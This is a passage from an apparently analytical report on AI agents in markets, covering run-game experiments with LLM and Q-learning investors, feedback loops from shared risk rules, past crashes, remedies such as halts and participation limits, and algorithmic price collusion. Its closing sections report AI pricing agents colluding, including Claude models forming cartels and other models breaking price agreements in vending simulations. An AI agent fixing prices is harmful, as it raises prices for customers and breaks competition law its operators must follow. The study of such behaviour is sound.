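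The LLM investors were 30 separate runs of the model DeepSeek R1 with identical prompts and the randomness setting at zero. They also behaved as theory predicts at low and high values of θ, but split in between because they had different expectations of what the others would do. At θ = 0.6, for example, they correctly worked out that staying pays only if fewer than 20 others redeem. Those that expected everyone to choose the better outcome stayed, while those that expected others to play safe, or prepared for the worst, redeemed. Tiny numerical differences between runs were enough to change the model's line of reasoning, so a fund manager could hardly predict the split.

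The researchers then hid θ and gave each investor its own estimate of it, which could be off by up to 0.05. This made the LLM investors' reasoning more alike. At θ = 0.55, all 30 reasoned that others would redeem if their estimates fell below a threshold, but 16 redeemed and 14 stayed. With the theoretical threshold of about 0.57, one would expect 21 or 22 redemptions, so the result matched theory only roughly. The ECB bulletin says that such estimates lead LLMs to take the same action, but that holds only when nearly all the estimates fall on one side of the threshold.

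The experiment used a single LLM, whose training data may well have included descriptions of such games. Anand and colleagues argue that the split is evidence against simple recall, since a model that had memorised a solution would give it every time. A version of the prompt that did not mention funds or investors gave similar results.

### The hot stove effect

The result that attracted the most attention came from a small change to the fund, which made θ the probability that the fund paid out at all. An investor who stayed received twice its share of the remaining assets with probability θ and nothing otherwise. The average payoff was the same as before, so an investor who cares only about averages should not change its behaviour. The LLM investors hardly changed theirs, but Q-learning investors now redeemed at nearly every level of θ, including levels at which staying was better whatever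 the others did.

Anand and colleagues attribute this to the hot stove effect, a term that Jerker Denrell and James March introduced in 2001. A cat burned by a hot stove avoids all stoves, so it never learns that most are cold.

Suppose θ is 0.8 and nobody else redeems. Staying pays 2 with probability 0.8, or 1.6 on average. The investor's estimate of the payoff from staying starts at the correct value, 1.6, and the learning rate is 0.1, as in the experiment. Each default cuts the estimate by a tenth, so five defaults in a row lower it to 1.44, 1.30, 1.17, 1.05 and then 0.94. The estimate is now below the certain payoff of 1 from redeeming, so the investor starts to redeem.

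Five defaults in a row have a probability of only 1 in 3,125, but training lasted 500,000 rounds. If the investor's estimate of the value of staying is too high, further experience corrects it. An estimate that is too low can persist, because the investor then stays only in random trials, which become rarer as training goes on.

The effect also spreads through the group, because a default affects every investor that stayed and their estimates fall together. Each investor that leaves also lowers the others' payoff from staying. Once the other 29 redeem, staying at θ = 0.8 pays only 1.05 on average, and a single default lowers an accurate estimate of that payoff to 0.94.

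Q-learning investors can't see what others do and learn only from their own payoffs, so none of this is herding in the strict sense. They come to behave alike because they use the same learning rule and suffer the same losses. The private estimates made their behaviour less alike. In the version without default risk, Q-learning investors with these estimates were divided over whether to redeem at intermediate values of θ, though more of them redeemed than theory predicts.

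Trial-and-error learners may all leave a sound fund, while LLM investors may split unpredictably between staying and leaving, so a supervisor who knows only that a fund's customers use AI knows little about the risk of a run. Anand and colleagues suggest that financial firms may need to find out whether and how their customers use AI tools.

### Prices in simulated markets

Researchers have also let LLM agents trade with one another and compared the resulting prices with the asset's true value. According to Hansen and Lee, Thomas Henning and co-authors found in 2025 that LLM traders kept prices close to the true value, whereas human traders in such experiments often produce bubbles. But the LLM traders knew the expected dividends and the interest rate, which are enough to calculate the asset's value. Agents that all do this calculation correctly will keep the price near the true value, no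 matter how alike they are.

Real investors have no such formula. In a 2025 study by M. Muntoni, LLMs had to predict prices from past prices alone. Hansen and Lee report that LLM traders' prices were also steadier and closer to true value than those of human traders, but that the result depended on the prompt's wording and the randomness setting. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which LLM traders also kept the price near the true value until they all received the same false commentary.

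Other simulations mix different kinds of trader. In Alejandro Lopez-Lira's 2025 simulated stock market, which anyone can download and modify, LLM agents trade against value investors, who look for cheap shares, and momentum traders, who buy what has been rising. This mix is closer to a real exchange, but it makes the results harder to interpret. Momentum traders follow others by design, so a bubble in a market full of them would be weak evidence that LLMs herd by themselves.

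### Why a herding test can miss common response

In the Federal Reserve experiment, each trader's signal was independent of the others, given the true value. This independence is necessary for measuring herding, but it rules out the situation Breeden described, in which many agents interpret the same news the same way.

Suppose five traders in the market with a fully adjusting price run on the same model. They read the same report, and the model gives all of them the same favourable signal, which is correct with probability 0.7. The traders and the market maker all treat the five signals as independent. All five traders buy, and the price rises from $50 to $98.57, even though the evidence justifies only $70. If the signal is wrong, they have driven a worthless share almost to $100. They would still get a perfect score on a herding test, because each followed its own signal.

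Agents behaved alike in the Federal Reserve experiment too. In one round, all the Claude 3.5 agents declined to trade on a bad signal at a price of 30 because they made the same calculation. With the colours reversed, every decision by Claude 3.5 was wrong. Hansen and Lee count these as errors rather than herding, but if thousands of investors in a market had used that model, they would have sold together on good news. The researchers acknowledge part of the problem, writing that agents that follow private information may make markets more varied, but that using AI to interpret the information could make the signals more alike.

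A test can separate the two effects by varying what agents read and what they see of one another:

| | Agents can't see earlier trades | Agents see earlier trades |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent reads different news | Starting point | Adds herding |
| All agents read the same news | Adds common response | Adds both |

The tester would run the same agents in all four settings and compare how strongly their decisions correlate. Since the price also reveals earlier trades, every agent should see the same prepared series of prices. The news should include false and ambiguous reports, because agreement on a correct report can be harmless. The agents should also keep the risk rules they would use in practice, because those rules can force them to sell together regardless of the model's output. Traders that gain by coordinating need a different test, since their profits depend on how rivals respond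 over many rounds.

If correlation rises mainly when agents can see earlier trades, delaying or limiting that information might reduce it. If it rises mainly when agents read the same news, hiding trades would do little, and the exchange would have to handle many sell orders arriving at once.

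## Preventing simultaneous selling

A cascade of sales can start when agents follow risk rules that require them to sell after a loss or when prices become more volatile. These rules protect each client, but thousands of agents may apply them to the same data and sell together.

### How the loop works

Under a common rule called volatility targeting, an agent sells some of a client's shares when prices move more than usual. Software often measures volatility using a variance estimate that equals 94% of the previous estimate plus 6% of the square of the latest daily price change. Suppose all agents use this formula and prices have been moving by about 1% a day.

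1. Bad news lowers the price by 4%. The variance becomes 0.94 × 1² + 0.06 × 4² = 1.90, so measured volatility rises from 1% to 1.38%.
2. To keep their clients' risk constant, the agents cut their exposure to 1/1.38, or about 73% of its earlier level.
3. They all sell at once, and the price falls by another percentage point.
4. With a total fall of 5%, measured volatility is 1.56%, and the rule allows only 64% of the original exposure. The agents sell again.

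Other rules make an agent sell after a loss. Suppose a client has $100 and never wants to have less than $80, which leaves a cushion of $20. The agent puts three times the cushion, or $60, into shares. If the price falls by 10%, the shares are worth $54 and the client has $94. The cushion is now $14, so the rule allows only $42 in shares, and the agent sells $12 worth.

Let k be the further fall caused by the sales that a fall of one unit triggers. An initial fall d leads to a further fall of kd, which leads to another of k²d, and so on. The total is

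T = d + kd + k²d + …

Everything after the first term equals k × T, so T = d + kT, which gives

T = d/(1 − k)

The multiplier is therefore 1/(1 − k), provided k is less than 1. For an initial fall of 2%, the results are:

| k | Second fall | Third fall | Multiplier | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4% | 0.08% | 1.25 | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.5% | 2 | 4% |
| 0.8 | 1.6% | 1.28% | 5 | 10% |

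A small increase in k adds far more to the total price fall when k is already high. Raising k from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the fall from 2.5% to 2.9%, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the fall from 10% to 20%. If k is 1 or more, the formula has no finite answer, and the price keeps falling until the agents finish selling, new buyers appear or the exchange stops trading.

The size of k depends on how much money follows such rules and how far sales move the price. If clients like the one with $100 own 5% of the market, a 10% fall makes their agents sell shares worth 12% of that stake, or 0.6% of the market. If selling 1% of the market lowers the price by 5%, these sales lower it by another 3%, so k is 0.3 and the multiplier is 1.43. A market that looks stable on a quiet day can become fragile if buyers withdraw. If the same sales then move the price twice as far, k is 0.6 and the multiplier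 is 2.5.

Kohli proposes estimating k from trading records by multiplying two slopes. The first measures how far the price falls on days when agents sell, and the second measures how much agents sell the day after a fall. If the price falls 0.5% when agents sell 10% of a day's volume, and agents sell 4% of a day's volume after a 1% fall, those sales lower the price by a further 0.2%, so k is 0.2. The estimate will be too high if bad news lowers the price and makes agents sell on the same day, because the first slope then includes the effect of the news.

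### What happened in 1987, 2007 and 2010

Portfolio insurance, a loss-based rule like the one in the example, covered $60–90 billion of American shares in October 1987. On 19 October, share prices fell by more than a fifth. According to the CFA Institute's *Stock Index Futures and Stock Market Activity in October 1987*, portfolio insurance accounted for 12 to 24% of sales of S&P 500 futures, which are contracts on the future value of a broad share index. The Los Angeles Times' *Wells a Major Index Trader in Stock Crash* (1987) reports that Wells Fargo sold about $2.1 billion of index futures for clients.

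The Brady Commission, a presidential task force, concluded that portfolio insurance had made the crash more severe, both directly and indirectly (Los Angeles Times, 1988). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, stressed that a sudden change in investors' perceptions had started the fall. The CFTC's *Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity During October 1987* (1988) rejects the idea that technical trading strategies set it off. Both accounts can be right, since bad news can start a fall that trading rules then amplify. The size of the fall alone doesn't show how much the rules added, because a 20% fall could come from a 16% shock with k at 0.2 or a 4% shock with k at 0.8. A supervisor needs records of who sold and why to tell these cases apart.

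In August 2007, several hedge funds that traded shares by statistical formulas made record losses within days. They bought some shares and bet against others, so a fall in the whole market should not have hurt them much. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2008) suggests that one or more large funds had to sell quickly to raise cash or reduce borrowing. This moved prices against funds with similar portfolios, which then cut their own positions. Market makers also appear to have put less money at risk from 8 August, which left fewer buyers. Khandani and Lo call their explanation speculative because the funds kept their positions secret and the evidence is indirect. If they are right, a fund can get caught in a selling loop with rivals whose positions it can't see, and a supervisor who watches only a share index may miss the loop.

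The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 shows how little selling the usual intermediaries could absorb. A large investor started a program to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined trades by more than 15,000 accounts on that day and the three days before. The 16 most active intermediaries, which they classified as high-frequency traders, together never held more than about 4,000 contracts.

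While the price was falling, high-frequency traders behaved much as they had on the three earlier days, with almost the same relationship between their trading and price changes. But shortly before trading paused, they sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, and the price fell further. They were also often the last to sell before a price drop. On the three earlier days, they made 34% of all sales that accepted a standing offer to buy, but 55% of those made immediately before the highest such offer fell.

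In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. In the 2017 version, they drew no causal conclusion from the link between high-frequency traders' trades and the price, since each affects the other.

### Kohli's simulation of investment agents

The largest simulation of this problem for AI investment agents appears in an October 2026 preprint by Kohli, an independent researcher. Its agents trade the shares of 20 large American companies, with underlying returns taken from real data for 1990 to 2022. Each agent has views on which shares will do well and applies automatic risk rules every day. Half the agents use a volatility target, and three in ten halve their exposure after a 15% loss.

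Kohli measures tail losses as the five-day fall in the share index that agents cause, at the level exceeded in only 1% of periods. This loss was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5% and 2.16% when they managed 15%, so it rose roughly with the square root of adoption. Ordinary volatility hardly changed, from 19.5% a year without agents to 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market, so a supervisor who watched only volatility would have missed the rise in tail losses.

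Kohli also compared the agents with a traditional robo-adviser, an automated service that used the same views but reviewed each client only every 21 trading days, with different clients on different days. The agents' tail losses were 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as the robo-adviser's, depending on the adoption rate. These ratios are imprecise because each setting had only three runs. At 5% adoption, the ratio was 1.82, plus or minus 0.79.

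The next table shows how several changes affected tail losses at 5% adoption:

| Change | Tail losses | Days on which the limit applied |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers instead of one dominant provider | +0.2% | – |
| Strong random noise in each agent's views | +12% | – |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% | – |
| Different risk parameters for different agents | −52% | – |
| Limit on agents' trading after heavy flows | −35% | 14.6% |
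| The last three changes together | −63% | 0.7% |

The effects of the last three changes overlap. If each had cut losses by the same percentage in combination as it did alone, the three would have cut losses by about 76%. Kohli found no measurable cost to clients from the combination. The percentage reductions are more reliable than the absolute losses, because Kohli compared runs with identical price shocks and clients. The 1.41% loss came from three runs, while another set of four runs with the same baseline gave 1.95%.

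Using models from different providers made no clear difference because agents mostly acted on their models' views by selling some shares to buy others, which left their total shareholdings almost unchanged. Agents left the market together because of their risk rules, which were the same whichever model they used.

Kohli built this separation into the simulation, but a real agent might let its language model decide whether to hold shares at all. Agents on the same model could then all leave the market after misreading the same news. In another of Kohli's experiments, a false pessimistic view lowered the index by 1.05% when it reached only the provider used by 80% of the agents, but by 0.19% when it reached only one of ten equal providers. A diversity of providers can therefore limit the damage from one provider's mistake, even if it does nothing about common risk rules.

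The results also depend on how sales move prices. Kohli assumes that selling four times as much moves the price only twice as far, which weakens the loop as sales grow. When prices fell in proportion to sales and every agent had risk rules, tail losses rose from 3.1% at 5% adoption to 10.5% at 20%. Even then, the estimated k reached only 0.06, a multiplier of 1.06. This estimate uses daily data and may miss faster effects, but it suggests that most of the loss came from agents reacting together to the same signal rather than from later rounds of sales.

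Kohli replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash, a fall of about 40%, by 8.6 percentage points. The three remedies reduced this to 2.5 points, with a margin of error slightly larger than that. In the slower decline of 2008, the agents sold early and bought back before the low, which was 1.5 points shallower. Simultaneous selling may therefore be most dangerous in fast crashes.

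### When agents expect others to sell

Kohli's agents follow fixed rules without considering what other agents will do. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) use a game-theoretic model in which financial institutions choose whether to run or stay. Running becomes more attractive when others are likely to run, as in the fund experiment in the previous section. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI will worsen existing weaknesses, such as heavy borrowing and a shortage of ready cash, because it processes information well, acts quickly and often relies on the same data. They expect calmer markets on ordinary days but faster and more severe crises.

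The two studies agree that quiet markets can hide a larger risk of extreme losses, but they differ on how easily rules can reduce that risk. In the order book from the first section, five agents that each sold 200 shares received an average of $97.70 per share, because buyers paid $99 for only the first 200 shares. If the agents agree to spread their sales evenly over five days, and new buyers offer $99 for 200 shares every day, every agent receives $99 per share. If no new buyers come, the average is still $97.70, but an agent can get $99 by breaking the agreement and selling all its shares first.

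An agent that sees a risk of a lasting fall therefore has a reason to sell before its turn, and more reason if it expects others to do the same. Kohli's staged sales work partly because no agent can do this. Real agents might learn to, or a broker might offer faster sales to attract clients, so a voluntary agreement is likely to fail when it is most needed. But Danielsson and Uthemann's prediction comes from a theoretical model, which explains why crises could get worse but not by how much.

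### Trading halts and price bands

A trading halt keeps a price fall from immediately triggering more sales. It gives buyers time to notice that the price is low, and owners time to check whether their agents are reacting to real news. During the Flash Crash, the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds when the price was about to drop too far. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders, and an auction set the reopening price. Prices then stabilised and began to recover.

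That doesn't prove the pause caused the recovery, and the pause did not protect other markets. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Some came from small investors' standing orders to sell if the price fell. A halt in one market can push sellers into another, so halts work best if exchanges coordinate them.

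A halt also does not change the rule that made agents sell. An agent whose rule is to cut its exposure to 73% will still try to sell when trading resumes. Unless new buyers have arrived, the halt only postpones the sale. Price bands are milder because they block only trades too far from a recent average price. They prevent extreme prices, but a seller may find no buyer within the band.

A trading halt harms owners mainly by stopping them from selling when they may urgently need cash, and the fear of this can bring sales forward. Suppose an agent could save 0.5% by selling slowly, but expects to lose 3% if a halt stops it from selling. It should sell at once if the probability of a halt is above 0.5/3, or about 17%. Agents that make the same calculation will all speed up at the same moment, and their sales make the halt more likely. In Avanidhar Subrahmanyam's 1994 model of this effect, traders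 advance their trades as a halt approaches, which can make prices more volatile.

China's experience in January 2016 fits this theory. A 5% fall in a major share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On both 4 and 7 January, the index reached the second threshold within minutes of the reopening. The regulator suspended the system after four trading days. The thresholds were so close together that sellers had good reason to hurry. But investors were also worried about the economy, and nobody can observe how far prices would have fallen without the halts.

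Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that halts will contain crises driven by AI. An exchange could at least test its thresholds with agents that know the rules, since a test with agents that ignore an approaching halt would not show the halt's main side effect. The exchange could also set its thresholds further apart.

### Frequent batch auctions

Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed frequent batch auctions in 2015. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and fill them all at a single price that balances supply and demand. In today's order books, when news arrives, a fast trader can accept an offer before a slower one has time to withdraw it. Batch auctions remove nearly all the advantage of such small differences in speed.

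Collecting orders and filling them in one auction removes one reason to rush but does not reduce the number of shares for sale. If the five agents sold their 1,000 shares in one auction, the price would be $97, the highest price with enough buyers. Each agent would receive slightly less than the $97.70 average in the order book, and the buyers who had offered $99 would pay only $97. If bids for another 500 shares at $98 arrived before the auction, the price would be $98.

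Batch auctions could also lower k indirectly. Market makers that lose less to faster traders can afford to bid for more shares, so each sale moves the price less. But market makers might still withdraw in a crisis, as they seem to have done in 2007.

Budish and his co-authors wanted to end a race for speed, and auctions every tenth of a second are too frequent to interrupt a loop that runs for hours or days. Auctions every few minutes would give more buyers time to respond, but everyone would have to wait, and traders would not know in the meantime whether they had reduced their risk. Each auction would also give agents a new occasion to act at the same time. A supervisor should therefore use batch auctions alongside slower selling, not in place of it, at least until someone has tested them with AI agents that share risk rules.

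### Staggered execution and varied risk rules

Spreading each large sale over several days reduces its effect on the price, because buyers have time to return. It can also keep measured risk from rising. In the volatility formula above, one fall of 5% raises volatility from 1% to 1.56%, but five daily falls of 1% leave it at 1%, so the rule triggers no further sales.

In Kohli's full simulation, staggering sales helped more with loss-based rules than with volatility rules. The reasoning above would suggest the opposite, since a loss-based rule registers the same 5% loss whether or not sales are staggered. Spreading sales over five days cut tail losses by 34% when all agents used loss-based rules and by 19% when all used volatility targets. Giving agents different parameters cut tail losses by 65% with volatility targets but had no clear effect with loss-based rules. With loss-based rules,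 slower selling gave the market time to absorb large orders, so the price fell less. Volatility rules reacted mainly to external movements, which slower selling could not prevent.

Varying the parameters works on an earlier step, between the rise in measured risk and the decision to sell. Brokers could give agents different volatility targets or different memory lengths in the volatility formula. This costs an exchange nothing, but some clients would get looser protection than others. A broker should keep the variation within the risk each client can bear and give a strict limit to any client who asked for one.

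Selling more slowly means clients lose more if the price keeps falling. It also needs a carefully chosen schedule. If every broker sells a fifth of its clients' shares at each day's close, they still sell simultaneously, in five smaller waves, and other traders can sell ahead of each one. Selling at random times within the day would make the waves less predictable.

Tying sales to trading volume can be dangerous too. The selling program in the Flash Crash was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume, regardless of price or time. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, its target for the next minute would be 900, and if panic raised the volume to 50,000, the target would rise to 4,500. But few willing buyers remained, so the high volume did not mean that the market could absorb more sales. By the time trading paused, offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that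 morning. A selling schedule should therefore slow down when standing offers to buy disappear, even if volume is high.

### Limits on agents' share of trading in stress

A participation limit also targets the effect of sales on the price, but it does so by forcing agents to trade less each day. In Kohli's main version, the limit took effect once agents' combined net trades exceeded 20% of a normal day's volume, and then capped them at 10% a day. Under that cap, agents wanting to sell 40% of a normal day's volume would need at least four days.

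A tighter limit, which started at 10% and capped trading at 5%, cut tail losses by 59% but applied on more than half of all days, making it effectively a permanent restriction on trading. The main version of the limit applied on fewer than one day in a hundred when combined with staggered sales and varied risk rules, so it makes sense to introduce those two measures first and keep the limit as a backstop.

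When the limit does apply, the chance to sell becomes scarce, and allocating it raises the same problems as allocating consoles or computing power. Serving the fastest agents first rewards speed, and giving agents shares in proportion to what they request encourages inflated requests. The operator also has to know which orders come from agents. A broker can label them, but owners would have a reason to hide the label or move to a platform that the limit doesn't cover.

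No single broker can see the combined flow, so brokers would have to pool their totals, as they could for Kohli's estimate of the effective number of decision-makers. Kohli adds random noise to the totals to protect individual clients. With 10 million clients, the limit worked as well as with exact figures. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the limit on an extra 23% of days. Publishing how close the market is to the limit might lead agents to sell early to avoid being caught by it, as they do before a halt. Kohli's agents could not anticipate the limit, so the simulation can't show how serious this would be.

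If agents still sell despite these rules, the remaining option is to add a buyer or lender. Danielsson and Uthemann propose central-bank facilities that start automatically, since officials may respond to machines too slowly. Ready cash would let some institutions keep assets they would otherwise have to sell after a price fall. But investors who count on this help may borrow more and take greater risks, so the facilities have to charge enough to discourage this, but not so much that institutions sell assets before turning to them.

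## How pricing agents keep prices above the competitive level

Sellers gain when their agents all keep prices high, unlike investors, who lose when their agents all sell at once. This holds only if undercutting the others isn't worthwhile for any of them.

### When undercutting doesn't pay

Suppose two sellers each earn $10 a round if both charge a high price and $6 if both charge the competitive price. A seller that undercuts its rival's high price earns $16 that round. The rival then charges the competitive price permanently, so both earn $6 in every later round.

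Let D = 16 be the profit from deviating, C = 10 the profit from colluding and N = 6 the profit from competing. The discount factor δ (γ in the Q-learning formula) is the value today of a dollar earned one round later. Keeping the high price is worth

C + δC + δ²C + … = C/(1 − δ)

and undercutting is worth

D + δN + δ²N + … = D + δN/(1 − δ)

Collusion therefore holds if

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N) = (16 − 10)/(16 − 6) = 0.6

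For a seller with a discount factor of 0.95, keeping the high price is worth $200 and undercutting is worth $130, so it keeps the price. For a seller with a factor of 0.5, the values are $20 and $22, so it undercuts. The high price then fails even if the other seller is patient, because the patient seller would only lose customers by waiting for the cut.

The two sellers may still sustain a smaller price increase. If it gives profits of 10, 8 and 6 instead of 16, 10 and 6, the threshold is (10 − 8)/(10 − 6) = 0.5, which the impatient seller just meets. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that, in a market with two sellers, each seller has to meet the threshold, and that the threshold rises with the price they try to sustain.

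Frequent price changes make the condition easy to meet. A seller that discounts profit by 5% a year has a discount factor of 0.95 if it sets prices once a year, but about 0.9999 if it sets them daily. A pricing agent can still be impatient if its prompt or training leads it to give little weight to later profit.

A threat also has to be credible, and a rival can't punish a cut it doesn't notice. If the rival notices with probability ρ, the threshold in Keppo and colleagues' model becomes

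(D − C)/[D − C + ρ(C − N)]

In the example, the threshold rises from 0.6 when the rival notices every price cut to 0.75 when it notices half of them and 0.94 when it notices one in ten. The threshold also rises with the number of sellers. When n sellers of identical goods share the profit equally, a seller that slightly undercuts the others can take nearly all of it, and competition would leave every seller with no profit. The threshold is then 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.8 for five.

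Collusion may not start even when these conditions are met, because charging the competitive price in every round is also a Nash equilibrium. Human cartels usually reach the high price by talking. Experiments can test whether software can reach it through prices alone.

### How Q-learning agents respond to a price cut

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, a 2020 paper by Emilio Calvano and three co-authors, gives the most influential explanation. Two Q-learning agents repeatedly set prices for similar products that each cost $1 to make. Each agent saw only the previous round's prices and tried random prices less often over time. A run ended when each agent's preferred response to every possible pair of previous prices had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds.

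Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, give the benchmarks for this market. The competitive price is $1.47, and each seller then earns $22.29 per 100 potential customers. A monopolist that owned both sellers would charge $1.92 and earn $33.75 from each. Researchers place results between these two points with the profit gain:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit)/(monopoly profit − competitive profit)

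Calvano and his co-authors found profit gains of roughly 70 to 90% with two agents. To find out why prices stayed high, they forced one agent to cut its price for a single round and then let both agents run freely again. The rival cut its price in the next round, both agents charged less for several rounds, and prices then gradually returned to their earlier level. The forced cut usually reduced the profit of the agent that made it.

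The patience condition explains why such behaviour could last. Under the market's demand formula, a seller whose rival charges $1.92 earns the most, $41.20, by charging about $1.66. The threshold for the discount factor is therefore (41.20 − 33.75)/(41.20 − 22.29), or about 0.39. Calvano's agents had a discount factor of 0.95, well above this threshold.

### Collusion or a failure to learn?

Critics doubt that Q-learning agents really collude. According to *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi, 2024), Waltman and Kaymak (2008) and Abada and Lambin (2023) argued that the agents settle on high prices early because they haven't explored enough, which would make the collusion spurious. Calvano and his co-authors accepted part of this argument in 2023, acknowledging that learning algorithms sometimes reach high prices even where collusion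 can't be an equilibrium. They also studied how the amount and kind of exploration affect this.

Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza described one way the agents' errors can become correlated, which they call spontaneous coupling. For example, the two sellers from the first section, who each earn $150 if both charge $9 and $200 if both charge $10, could use agents that remember no prices and care only about the current round, so neither agent can punish the other for cutting its price.

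1. Both agents estimate that $9 earns 170 and $10 earns 160, so both charge $9. Each earns 150.
2. With a learning rate of 0.1, their estimates for $9 fall to 168, then 166.2, and drop below 160 after seven rounds.
3. Both agents switch to $10 in the same round. Each earns 200, and their estimates for $10 climb towards 200.
4. If one agent later tries $9 and earns 300, its estimate for $9 rises only to about 174, so it goes back to $10.

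Charging $9 would earn more in every round, whatever the rival did. The agents miss this because they had the same experiences at the same time and drew the same wrong conclusion. They would switch to $9 if they also learned what each untried price would have earned.

The forced price cut is the best reply to this objection, because agents without memory of prices could not have produced the retaliation Calvano observed. A tester can also hide rivals' prices from the agents and let them learn again. If prices stay as high as before, punishment can't be what keeps them high.

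Another objection is that Q-learning is too slow for real markets. A shop that changed its price once a day would need 274 years to complete 100,000 rounds. Fish and colleagues cite den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, among others, for the argument that firms would not use such algorithms because they take too long to train and competitors can easily exploit them. Newer algorithms learn faster. Friedrich and colleagues trained agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method that adjusts a neural network directly towards more profitable behaviour. These agents reached a collusive outcome within 20,000 rounds.

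Whether a high price comes from punishment or poor learning matters to a supervisor, though not to customers. If the cause is poor learning (spurious collusion), prices should fall as sellers buy better algorithms that find the profitable price cut. If the cause is punishment (genuine collusion), better algorithms might sustain the high price more reliably.

### LLM agents in the same market

Fish and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same task as Calvano's agents, in runs of 300 rounds. The prompt contained the cost, a price ceiling and the notes the agent had written for itself in the previous round. It also listed both sellers' prices and the agent's own sales and profit for up to 100 earlier rounds. It omitted the demand formula and the fact that the rival was a program. The agents couldn't exchange messages.

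Both versions of the prompt told the agent to maximise long-run profit. The first repeated this goal and warned against actions that undermine profitability. The second encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. In 21 runs with each version, prices ended above the competitive level. Prices were higher with the first version, sometimes above $1.92, and profits came close to the monopoly level. With the second, the average price was $1.69 and the profit gain was 55%.

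The extra sentence gave the agents no new information, since agents with either prompt all answered yes when asked whether a lower price usually sells more. The wording appears to have changed what the agents gave weight to. A shopkeeper who writes such a prompt could therefore raise prices across a market without intending to.

The agents' notes suggest that fear of a price war kept prices up. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The researchers returned to early rounds of finished runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent's next price rose by about 4 cents on average, while a sentence about undercutting lowered it by about 4 cents. This is evidence that the plans influenced prices, although 4 cents is only about 5% of a monopolist's markup.

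Actual retaliation was mild. With the profit-focused prompt, a rival's 10-cent cut led to a cut of about 1 cent in the next round and about 2 cents in total over all later rounds. If both sellers charge $1.80, the demand formula implies that a 10-cent cut lasting one round would earn an extra $2.80 per 100 potential customers and that this retaliation would cost about $1.10, so the cut would still be profitable. The agents may therefore have kept prices high because they expected a harsher response than they would have received, which puts the result somewhere between tacit and spurious collusion. But the estimate comes from ordinary price movements and could miss a sharper reaction to a large cut. A forced price cut, like Calvano's, would show whether it does.

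Prices also stayed above the competitive level when demand varied at random, when one product was better than the other, and when the two sellers used different prompts. In the last case, the agent whose prompt mentioned lower prices earned more than its rival, so a seller may be able to profit from a competitor's more cautious agent.

In February 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and the profit-focused prompt. The average price was high, at $1.79, but the profit gain was only 43%. If both sellers had always charged $1.79, the gain would have been 89%, so prices must have differed considerably between sellers, rounds or runs.

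### Agents that can talk to each other

Real agents may have access to email or chat. Huang and colleagues had three agents sell identical goods with a cost of 10 and let them message one another over ten rounds. The agent with the lowest price won the sale. The researchers counted a run as collusion if prices rose over the ten rounds or stayed high, meaning a sale price of at least 15.

This happened in one of five runs with a basic prompt, in none of five when the prompt also recommended long-term thinking, and in three of five when it added a patient, reward-seeking personality. With so few runs, chance could easily explain the difference between none and three. Counting every upward trend as collusion can also overstate how often it occurs, because prices can recover from an early price war and still be close to cost. The experiment shows that such agents sometimes raise prices together,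 but it is too small to show reliably how often.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a simulated vending business that, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, covers a full year of ordering, pricing and negotiating with suppliers. In a competitive version, several models run machines at the same location. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6, tested in February 2026, formed a cartel with its competitors, and that the price of bottled water rose to $3. The model wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!"

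Later versions of Claude behaved differently from one another. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 declined to raise prices with a competitor because it thought this was risky and probably against the rules. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 was the only one of three competing models to propose collusion, and that it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

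Agents that agree on prices by message form an ordinary cartel rather than colluding tacitly, and their agreement can break down quickly. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a summer 2026 test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email one another under pseudonyms. In one deal, all three models bought drinks for $1.50, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026, quoting TechCrunch). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* counts 11 broken truces by Opus 5, two by GPT and one by Kimi.

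A machine can earn more by slightly undercutting the others. If 300 customers split evenly between three machines charging $2.15, each machine earns 100 × $0.65 = $65. A machine that charges $2.14 and attracts all 300 earns 300 × $0.64 = $192. But Sol had also promised that everyone would sell out within a couple of days. If each machine held only 100 drinks and would sell them all anyway, the lower price would only sell them sooner and earn $1 less.

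### Which differences between sellers lower prices

In most of these experiments, sellers use the same model, see the same data and have the same goal. Keppo and colleagues tested what happens when sellers differ. Their agents ran on a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters and set prices in Calvano's market. The prompt stated each agent's discount factor. They ran each condition ten times, ending a run when prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

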